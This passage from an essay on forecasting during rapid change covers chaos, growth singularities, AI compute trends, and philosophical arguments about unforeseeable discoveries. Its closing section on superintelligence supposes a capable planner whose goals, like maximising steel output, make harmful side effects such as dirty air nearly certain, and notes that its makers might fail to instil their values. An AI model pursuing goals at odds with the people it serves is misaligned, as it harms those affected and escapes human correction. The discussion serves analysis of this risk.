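If forecast errors grow twice as fast, a planner can forecast only half as far ahead, but making her data twice as accurate extends her horizon only by the time an error takes to double. Suppose she knows the state of the economy to within 1%, can tolerate an error of 50%, and finds that her errors double every two years. An error of 1% has to double between five and six times to reach 50%, so her horizon is about 11 years. Data ten times as accurate would add just under 7 years, and data a hundred times as accurate about 13. If errors doubled every month instead, her original horizon would be less than six months,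 and the tenfold improvement in her data would add little more than three months.

This limit can apply even when the forecaster knows the rule perfectly. Angelidis and colleagues study the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Their formula implies that a computer working to 16 decimal digits can calculate about 46 steps before it has fewer than two correct digits left, and that each further digit of precision adds only about 3.3 steps. Beyond that point, a forecaster can still give probabilities. For example, about a third of the values in a long run are above 0.75 from almost any starting point.

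But the formula is too simple for most real systems. The review *Predictability* calls it "too naive to be of actual relevance", partly because λ is an average rate that holds only for very small errors. According to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon may be unrelated to λ when a system has fast and slow parts.

The atmosphere is such a system, and Lorenz argued that better data could extend its forecast horizon only up to a limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that his theory covers flows in which small-scale errors spread to larger scales and errors double faster at smaller scales. Suppose the last doubling before a forecast fails takes five days, the one before it two and a half days, and so on. A better instrument makes the initial error smaller, which adds ever shorter doublings at the start, but all the doublings together never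 take more than ten days. Lorenz estimated the limit at about an hour for a single cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Recent weather models suggest that how far ahead a forecaster can predict also depends on what the forecaster leaves out. These models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Sceptics once estimated that learning the weather from data would take some 10³⁰ years of records. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the models' success to training data that omit small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions affect large weather patterns without inheriting their rapid error growth. The team tested this on versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by different amounts of time. The version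 with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, which captures faster motions, did so for only 2.0 days.

A forecaster of a rapid transition might likewise see further ahead by ignoring most of the daily news. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that models of this kind fail to forecast unprecedented weather extremes, and a rapid transition would also be unprecedented.

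### Where the comparison with weather fails

Meteorologists can measure how fast their errors grow because they make forecasts every day and soon see how wrong they were. Nobody has measured this rate for whole societies, and the two-year doubling time in the planner's example is invented. A rapid transition might also change the error growth rate λ itself, whereas the physical laws behind the weather stay the same.

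Errors in human affairs do not always grow. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which sellers and buyers repeatedly adjust the quantity and price of a product. The market settles down, cycles or becomes chaotic depending on the shapes of supply and demand, and errors in the starting figures keep growing only in the chaotic case. If an error of 10% in this season's estimate becomes 8% next season and 6.4% the season after, shortening the seasons makes the market predictable sooner. Whether speed reduces or improves foresight therefore depends on whether errors grow or shrink.

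Unlike the weather, people can also react to a forecast. A government that foresees a grain shortage may import enough to prevent it, which makes the forecast false but keeps the food supply steadier than it would have been.

Still, there are good reasons to think that some of history is as sensitive to small changes as the weather. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagine a twentieth century in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born girls. They are sure that history would have gone differently but doubt that anyone can know how. This is a strong argument against forecasting who will hold power, but a much weaker one against forecasting things like how many people will have electricity.

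Sotala also reports a result that fits the error formula badly. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. To triple her horizon through better data alone, the planner in the earlier example would have to cut her starting error from 1% to 0.0004%. The best forecasters presumably gained their advantage in some other way, and Sotala points to their skill at judging which factors mattered. Forecasts could therefore improve in ways that the comparison with weather would rule out.

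### Growth that reaches infinity

Both arguments so far assume a steady rate of change. Several writers have instead modelled growth that speeds itself up, as

dx/dt = k x^(1+ε).

Here x might be population or knowledge, k sets the initial pace, and ε measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If ε is zero, x grows by the same percentage each year for ever. If ε is even slightly above zero, the percentage rises as x rises. Rearranging and integrating gives

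x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε),

where x₀ is the starting value. The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(εkx₀^ε), and at that moment x becomes infinite.

The date at which the model reaches infinity is extremely sensitive to ε. With x₀ at 1 and k at 3% a year, the model takes 33 years to get there if ε is 1, 333 years if ε is 0.1, and more than 3,000 years if ε is 0.01. A forecaster whose data can't distinguish 0.01 from zero therefore can't tell whether the model will ever reach infinity.

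Some economists reject equations in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, because this is impossible. Sandberg thinks that standard is too strict, since a model can describe the present well even if it must eventually fail.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, took a similar view of the infinity in their own equations. They fitted curves of this type to world population since the year 0, world output and several stock indices. They wrote that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and compared the process to a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin rattles faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but friction and air drag bring a real coin to an abrupt stop. On this reading, the infinity marks the rough date of a structural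 break.

Their date of 2052, give or take ten years, looks too precise. A simple version of the curve put the population singularity at 2078, and a version with added oscillations fitted the data almost as well with a date of 2079 as with 2056. They also counted the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if both acceleration and slowdown count as support for it.

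The curves also don't indicate what comes after the break. Johansen and Sornette suggested a severe recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets. These futures are very different, but Johansen and Sornette were still able to list them.

### A horizon that moves

A curve of this type also shows why shrinking foresight need not produce a wall. When ε is 1, each doubling takes half the time left before the blow-up date, so three doublings take seven-eighths of it. A forecaster who can see three doublings ahead therefore sees 70 years ahead when the date is 80 years away, seven years ahead when it is eight years away, and seven months ahead when it is eight months away.

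The furthest point she can foresee keeps moving forward but always falls short of the date, so she might easily mistake the date for a barrier. In this case, each passing year moves that point forward by only a month and a half, compared with a full year under steady growth.

This makes precise Lorrey's claim in the 1998 debate that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people approach it. Another member of the mailing list replied in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (den Otter, 1998) that superintelligence arriving would be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away. The two claims are compatible, because an event can have a fixed date even if how far ahead people can foresee depends on when they make the forecast.

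### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from such a curve is that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made it in *Doomsday*, where they argued that a population whose members can communicate may become more productive as it grows. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the growth equation to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and found ε to be about 1. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

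The rounded formula that Yakovenko gives divides 180 billion by the number of years left until doomsday. It gives about 1.8 trillion people for early October 2026, five weeks before that date. For 2023 it gives about 53 billion, while the World Bank's figure is 8.06 billion.

However, the formula did well for several decades. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

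The growth rate told a different story, as a comparison with the dates in Johansen and Sornette shows:

| Period | Actual population | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 billion | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Population stayed above the formula's projection for so long because it had started well above it. Growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970 and was falling, while the formula implied it would keep rising. Someone tracking growth rates could have spotted the structural break long before someone tracking only the total.

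The break came from a change in the mechanism behind population growth. Johansen and Sornette set out a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports extra people, so output per person stays at subsistence level. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the case where ε is 1. This loop continues only while extra output leads to extra people. Sandberg reports a suggestion by Heylighen that parents switched to having fewer children and investing more in each.

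The formula was therefore wildly wrong about 2026, but it did support the forecast that this pattern of growth could not last until then. Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity this way, and in this case they were right. The formula gave only a latest date for the break, which came more than half a century earlier.

Yakovenko's new fit shows how tempting it is to extend such curves. He finds that population followed a similar curve, one that reaches infinity in 2030, from about 1700 to 2000 and has since been below it. He smooths the infinity into a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. He gets the fall by choosing a symmetrical curve, which has to come down as fast as it went up. The peak is also doubtful, because the world added about 87 million people a year between 1999 and 2023, and at that pace it would have passed 8.23 billion in 2025.

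### A century in ten years

A short horizon matters most when people need more time to respond than the horizon gives them. If a government can foresee a problem only six months ahead but takes two years to pass a law, an accurate forecast won't help it legislate in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the difficulty by imagining that all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happened in the decade after 1925.

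In the compressed history, nuclear fission is discovered in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

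MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same history would simply happen faster. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because people and institutions are hard to speed up. They therefore also imagine technology changing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

This doesn't show that the decade would be unforeseeable. In the second version, a forecaster could predict the same things as before if she had time to think, but she would have only a tenth of her former working hours. The loss would also vary from subject to subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machines to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. The horizon for a new drug might then hardly change, while the horizon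 for software shrank to weeks. (How far such frictions would slow the whole transition is a separate question.)

Forecasters might get faster as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers could help decision-makers considerably, although human brains and institutional schedules would still hold them back. If machines made forecasts as quickly as other machines changed the world, the limit would be how quickly people could read the forecasts and act on them.

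### Fast but regular

Artificial intelligence is a test case for whether fast change is unpredictable. MacAskill and Moorhouse collected the main trends up to early 2025. The computation used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every five and a half months. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. The price of running a model at least as good as one from late 2022 had fallen 500-fold in less than three years.

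Training computation doubled more than 30 times between 2010 and 2025 at a fairly steady average rate, so rapid change did not make extrapolation fail for this measure. If forecasters could predict only three doublings ahead, a forecast made in 2010 would have been limited to about 17 months.

The test is weaker than it looks, though. Analysts described the trend after much of it had happened, and they tend to focus more on measures that turned out to be regular. Computation is also an input that companies choose when they set their budgets, and the abilities it produces are harder to foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that performance on established tests often improves predictably, but that new abilities appear in "subtle and surprising ways". Their example is the step from GPT-2, a language model that wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, to GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated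 questions about law and science. Someone extending the curve in GPT-2's day could have forecast the amount of computation quite well without knowing that it would produce a model that could answer such questions.

The figures behind the trend can also be used to forecast a structural break, the point at which the trend ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop further growth. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years, until roughly 2031.

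Feedback could instead push progress above the trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that when AI research effort matches human research effort, it would be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by about 4% a year. After that point, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in less than a decade.

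How explosive this would be depends on how much the extra effort yields. Under Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment. If the law applied to machine research, effort growing 25-fold a year would produce such findings about 80 times as fast as effort growing 4% a year, but the pace would then stay constant. The transition would be rapid, but a forecaster who knew the law could predict the new pace.

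A model by Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, has stronger feedback. In Sandberg's account, it starts when machines approach human ability in computer science. Money buys computers, which join the research community, and the larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar, which is initially four years. The model reaches infinity in between four and five years at one level of spending, in about 11 years at a tenth of that level, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth. Spending changes the time to infinity much less than one might expect, but the model gives no starting date.

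A steady trend can't rule out such feedback, because weak feedback barely changes the trend at first. If something initially grows 4.5-fold a year and ε is 0.01, it would be growing about 5.1-fold a year five years later. Noisy data could easily hide that difference, yet the equation would reach infinity about 66 years from the start. With an ε of 0.1, it would reach infinity in under seven years, but the acceleration would show up within a year or two. The regular trends are therefore good evidence against strong feedback up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about what happens once machines do most of the research.

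## Discoveries and possibilities nobody has listed

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast research would speed up still wouldn't know what researchers would find. Much of what happens in the next fifty years will depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, and she can't list an invention as a possible outcome if she has never thought of it. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. Better data can reduce errors in measuring today's weather, but they don't help here because there is nothing yet to measure.

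### Popper's five steps

The best-known argument from future knowledge comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the view that history follows scientific laws from which people can work out its next stages, as Marxists believed they could for the fall of capitalism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument:

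1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development that would support such predictions.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

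Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept the first step, and it is hard to deny after antibiotics and the atomic bomb. His argument for the second step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

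Popper granted that this was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. A British engineer in 1860 could have predicted that Japanese engineers would learn to build railways, because that knowledge was new only to Japan, but humanity as a whole has no more advanced society to consult.

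Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people don't know yet, then nobody knows them yet. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor hasn't shown that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The objection is logically correct but does little damage to Popper's argument, which needs only the extra premise that people will go on making discoveries nobody anticipated. The article accepts that as a good bet. With this premise, the argument rests partly on experience, and not only on the "strictly logical reasons" Popper claimed for it.

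The third step is weaker, because knowledge can influence history without deciding all of it. Popper acknowledged this when he wrote that he had ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the outcome. The philosopher McDonough summarises the argument as the claim that unforeseen advances might thwart any prediction of human development. They might, but a forecast exposed to that risk can still be right nine times out of ten.

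Another of Popper's arguments bears more directly on extrapolated trends. Most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. Popper also complained that historicists confuse trends with laws. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so a forecaster has to explain the trend before relying on it.

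### The wheel and the planet

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point about future knowledge with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

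MacIntyre used the story to illustrate radical conceptual innovation, one of his four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, according to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*. The others were people's inability to predict some of their own future actions, the game-like way people try to outguess one another in social life, and pure chance. He had already argued, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that the things social scientists study lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires.

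Two replies to MacIntyre appeared the same year. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected his position, under which there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but argued that many events are unpredictable because they consist partly of how people interpret themselves. For example, workers who stay at home are on strike only if that is roughly how they understand what they are doing. A forecaster who lacks the idea of a strike might predict that the factory will be empty without predicting a strike.

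The wheel is an unusually good example for MacIntyre, because a good description of a wheel is nearly enough to make one. Most discoveries aren't like that. In the 1840s two astronomers, Adams and Le Verrier, independently worked out that an unseen planet could explain the irregular orbit of Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Galle then found Neptune at the Berlin observatory, a discovery they had predicted. Popper could answer that the new knowledge was the calculation, which nobody had predicted. But then his argument rules out much less, since people could still foresee much of what telescopes and laboratories will find.

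More often, people can predict that a discovery will come, and roughly when, without knowing its content. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in fifteen years, and finished in 2003. Its planners could not have written out the sequence in advance. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who expected television without knowing how to build a set. MacIntyre's forecaster could also have avoided his difficulty by predicting that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes what the wheel does without describing the wheel, though it gives no date.

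### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, developed Popper's argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* and in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview for Walker. His example is someone in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know they could use it to produce power, so the forecaster would not have listed nuclear energy as a possibility.

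Deutsch then supposes that somebody had told the forecaster about nuclear energy. She might have reasoned that it would largely replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. She would have been wrong, partly because she could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. A forecaster who knows about one discovery can therefore still get its effects wrong because she doesn't know about others, including new political and moral ideas.

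Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation (one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts), from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, even though people might one day learn to move the planet and want to. He thinks this would take extreme changes in the human condition, whereas people already affect the Earth's atmosphere. His comparison suggests that questions can usefully be sorted by how much new knowledge it would take to change the answer.

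He goes further in a passage from his book, quoted on the web page noah's notes, where he says that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. In the interview, he accordingly rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

This stronger claim is doubtful. Nobody knows whether an experimental drug works until its trials are over, yet roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, and investors use such figures. Deutsch could reply that the figure holds only while companies keep developing drugs in much the same way. That is true, but a conditional figure can still be useful. He also told Walker that scientists can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years.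 Yet he wants people to build defences against asteroids, which would change that chance. By his own argument about Mars, the calculation holds only if nobody intervenes.

His favourite successes are also mixed evidence. He praised the dissident Andrei Amalrik's *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, and considered its date only five years out. The Soviet Union formally ended in 1991, without the war with China that Amalrik had expected to bring it down. Someone with a good explanation may predict the outcome correctly and still be wrong about when and how it happens.

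### What speed adds

Popper's argument applies just as well to slow times. The wheel was as hard to foresee in a society that invented something once in a thousand years as it would have been in a faster one. Walker asked Deutsch whether someone in Ming China could have predicted its future better than an American can predict America's today. Deutsch replied that people in a static society can make predictions that hold as long as the society survives. For centuries they may be right about their great-great-grandchildren's diseases, until nature or other people destroy the society. He said that in a dynamic society, the future is opaque even if the society survives.

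Faster research means more unforeseen discoveries take effect before a given date. Suppose that discoveries big enough to upset a certain forecast arrive at random, once every 25 years on average. The chance that none arrives in ten years is e^(−10/25), or about 67%. If research ran ten times as fast, one would arrive every two and a half years on average, and the chance would fall to e^(−4), or about 2%. To keep the 67% chance, a forecaster could look only one year ahead.

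Faster research also leaves less time between a discovery and its consequences, as with the atomic bomb in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century. And it could move questions from one of Deutsch's groups to the other. Forecasters can safely predict the orbit of Mars for the next century because people are nowhere near able to change it. If a thousand years of engineering took place in that century, they could be less sure. Each discovery would be no harder to imagine than before, but forecasters would have to allow for more discoveries on more questions.

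### Possibilities that nobody can state

Popper and Deutsch were concerned with what people will come to know. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the broader claim that nobody can state in advance what the possibilities are.

Physicists start with a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. A planet's state consists of its position and momentum, and Newton's laws determine how that state changes. Chaos can make the changes impossible to calculate far ahead, but the set of possible states stays the same. Longo and colleagues argue that evolution has no such fixed set. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so the states that matter are the functions each part serves in the organism, and evolution keeps producing new functions.

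One of Kauffman's standard examples is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that keeps a fish at a steady depth and probably evolved from the lungs of early fish. Nobody listing what those lungs did would have included keeping a fish at a steady depth. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them. Longo and colleagues call this relation "enablement", because the bladder makes such a worm possible without causing it to evolve.

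Kauffman and his colleagues conclude that nobody can write equations for the evolution of life, because nobody can name the variables beforehand. They say nobody could solve such equations either, since that would require describing the niches that organisms will evolve into. They argue that the possible uses of any part of an organism are indefinite and have no natural order, so no algorithm could list them. Kauffman has extended the argument to the economy, where a screwdriver, for example, can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. He also argues that each new product creates openings for others, as the web did for search engines.

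Longo and colleagues also point out that most possible complex things will never exist. Even if all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe did nothing but make proteins 200 amino acids long, at the fastest rate physics allows, making every possible one would take 10³⁹ times the age of the universe. (Their assumptions seem to give about 10¹¹⁹ times, which strengthens the point.) But a set too large to explore can still be easy to describe, as the phrase "every chain of 200 amino acids" does for these proteins. Longo and colleagues accept this distinction, since they note that a cooling glass also never reaches most of its possible states, though physicists can describe them all within one stable space. Their case therefore depends on the uses of things rather than the number of possible arrangements.

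A critic can object that this is a fact about descriptions, because a swim bladder was always possible as an arrangement of atoms and was missing only from a list of functions. Longo and colleagues would answer that selection acts on functions. For forecasting they seem right, because nobody planning for the future cares where each atom will be. But a forecaster can describe functions more broadly. "Some animals will control how deep they float" would have covered the swim bladder even if nobody had thought of it.

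Evolution also repeats itself. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopus and vertebrate eyes are strikingly similar, although they evolved independently. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many such cases in *Life's Solution* (2003) and argued that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions. If he is right, someone who had seen eyes evolve once could reasonably have expected them to evolve again, even without being able to list every niche where animals would use them.

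The pace at which new things appear can also be regular. In *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014) built on Kauffman's idea that each new thing opens the way to others, using a model in which someone draws coloured balls from an urn. Each time a colour comes out for the first time, they add several balls of entirely new colours. In the version that best fits their data, new colours keep appearing but make up a shrinking share of the draws. They found this pattern in the words of books, in edits to Wikipedia and in the songs people chose to hear online. The model gives the number of novelties without describing them, but it assumes the rule for adding new colours stays the same.

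### A probability for "something else"

Philosophers call the entry for "something not on this list" a catch-all, and a forecaster who adds one has to estimate its probability. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, published a method for doing this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a naturalist has caught N butterflies, and n₁ of them belong to species she has caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is

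n₁ / N.

The same method could apply to a record of surprises. If a historian has recorded 100 events that surprised forecasters, and 20 of them are of types that occur only once in the record, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 20%. If an event picked at random from the 100 had come last, the chance that it was of a new type would be 20%, because 20 of them share their type with no other event. If the events came in no particular order, the chance for the 101st should be about the same.

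The estimate is attractive because it requires no description of the new type, but it depends on how the historian sorts her events. If she treats each financial crisis as its own type, such as "1929", "1997" and "2008", almost all the types will occur once, and the estimate will be close to 100%. If she uses only the types "economic", "military" and "medical", it will be close to zero. She has to choose types that matter for the decision at hand, and two careful historians might choose differently.

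The 20% figure also applies to each surprise, not to each year. With one surprise a year, the chance of a new type that year is 20%. With ten a year, and the same 20% for each, the chance of at least one new type is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Faster change therefore makes a new type more likely in any given year, if it brings more surprises of the kind already on record. A structural break would undermine that assumption, and the 20% would then be almost no guide to the surprises that followed.

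### Making room for a new outcome

Forecasters also need a rule for updating their probabilities when someone thinks of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning covers the opposite case. If outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2, and new evidence rules out C, the forecaster divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 and keeps their ratio at three to two.

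*"Reverse Bayesianism"* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives a rule for revising probabilities when a forecaster thinks of a new possibility, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and then thinks of C. If she gives C a probability of 0.2, she multiplies the old ones by 0.8, which makes A 0.48 and B 0.32. The rule preserves the ratio of A to B, but it doesn't determine what probability she should give C.

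Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the ratio isn't always rational. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and suspects an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility should lower the probability of an affair much more than it lowers the probability that the two are just good friends, since good friends would plan a party together.

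The same problem arises with discoveries. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 gave coal a 60% chance of being the main source of energy in 2000 and oil a 40% chance. She then hears about nuclear power and gives it 20%. Reverse Bayesianism would leave coal at 48% and oil at 32%. But nuclear power competes mainly with coal, in power stations, and can't easily run a car. She might more sensibly take most of the 20% from coal, leaving coal at 43% and oil at 37%.

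Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, found a case in which the rule, applied generally, contradicts itself. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. "Tails" and "lion" then both have a probability of 0.5. You now learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give that outcome 0.1. Keeping the old ratio of heads to tails gives different results from keeping the old ratio of heads to lion:

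| Outcome | Before | Keeping heads equal to tails | Keeping heads equal to lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Tails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Lion | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Stonehenge | not considered | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The middle column is obviously right, because the coin is fair whatever its tails side shows. But you know this from understanding coins, and the rule doesn't specify which ratio to keep. An outcome a forecaster has never considered may be a new rival to the old ones, like nuclear power, or a new version of one of them, like Stonehenge. She can't tell which until someone has described the outcome and she understands it.

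A catch-all avoids some of this trouble. If the forecaster of 1900 had reserved 20% for "something else", she could have moved part of that to nuclear power when she heard of it, without changing her probabilities for coal and oil. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends a view of this sort, in which new possibilities refine what a person's beliefs already covered, so ordinary Bayesian theory can accommodate them.

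However, the forecaster can hardly use evidence to update the probability of a catch-all in a principled way. To update on a fall in the price of coal, she would have to estimate how likely the fall was if "something else" were going to replace coal. That likelihood would be different for nuclear power than for a new way of burning wood, and the catch-all includes both, along with everything she hasn't imagined. So she tends to leave its probability where she first put it.

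Even so, reserving 20% stops her from giving coal and oil more than 80% between them, and it gives her a reason to keep some money unspent. But it doesn't help her decide what to spend the money on, or even whether the unlisted outcome would be welcome. Similarly, a doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance that her patient has a disease nobody has described yet has good reason to order more tests and avoid drastic surgery, but she can't prescribe anything for the disease.

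## Predicting minds more capable than the forecaster

Popper's argument would hold even if people made every future discovery themselves. Vinge expected minds far more capable than ours to make the discoveries and the decisions. That adds a problem for forecasters, who can't easily work out what someone much cleverer than they are will do. Writers have illustrated this with a chess computer and with the way animals see people.

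### Deep Blue's next move

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Yudkowsky used the match to state the strong version of Vinge's view. On this view, a person must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. A superintelligence would be better than people at everything, so they would have to be at least as intelligent as it is to know what it would do. The future after such a mind appears is therefore unpredictable.

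The premise about chess is true if it means predicting every move. Anyone who could do that could play the same moves and be as strong as the machine. (A person could also predict every move by using a second copy of Deep Blue, but she would then be relying on an equally strong player.) Some of the moves are much easier to predict. If Kasparov takes a queen and Deep Blue can take back in only one way, a beginner can guess the reply. A forecaster who was right about nine moves in ten would know a good deal about how the machine plays, even though she would have only a 1.5% chance of predicting all of its moves in a 40-move game and would probably lose to it because of the ones she missed.

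The larger problem is that the argument starts with moves and ends with results. Chess has a standard way of predicting results, the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Between equals the expected score is 0.5, and the result is as uncertain as it can be. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A spectator who learned the rules yesterday can use these figures. As the gap widens, she can explain fewer of the stronger player's moves, but she can be surer who will win.

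This kind of forecast relies on ratings, which summarise past games against rated opponents, and the first superintelligence would have no such record. It also works only when skill decides the result. For example, a careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent. When two players are equally strong, each has an expected score of 0.5, so a future contested by several evenly matched superhuman minds might be harder to predict than one run by a single mind.

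### Known goals and unknown moves

Yudkowsky doesn't accept the strong claim. He calls the forecaster's situation "Vingean uncertainty". On the website Arbital, he wrote that people considering a sufficiently intelligent agent become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

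A toy calculation shows both effects. Suppose the possible plans for a project have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the planner's scale. The planner examines some of them and picks the best. An outsider sees the same plans but can't tell which are good.

| Plans examined | Chance that the outsider guesses the choice | Chance that the choice falls in the top 1% of the scale |
|---|---|---|
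| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |

A more capable planner, who can examine more plans, is harder to predict in the middle column but easier in the last.

But the scale ranks outcomes by the planner's goals. Suppose the planner wants to make as much steel as possible, and an outsider wants to know how clean the air will be. If steel output and air quality are unrelated, the air could turn out anywhere between the cleanest and the dirtiest possible, however many plans the planner examines. If the plans that make the most steel are also the dirtiest, the planner's skill makes dirty air nearly certain. And if the outsider is wrong about what the planner wants, she will confidently predict an outcome that nobody is trying to bring about.

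Vingean uncertainty therefore requires known goals. The rules of chess set the goal, and a trip to the airport has a clear destination, but forecasters would have to find out what a superintelligence wanted. Bostrom thought in 1998 that they might infer this from its makers' values, but that works only if the makers succeed in passing those values on.

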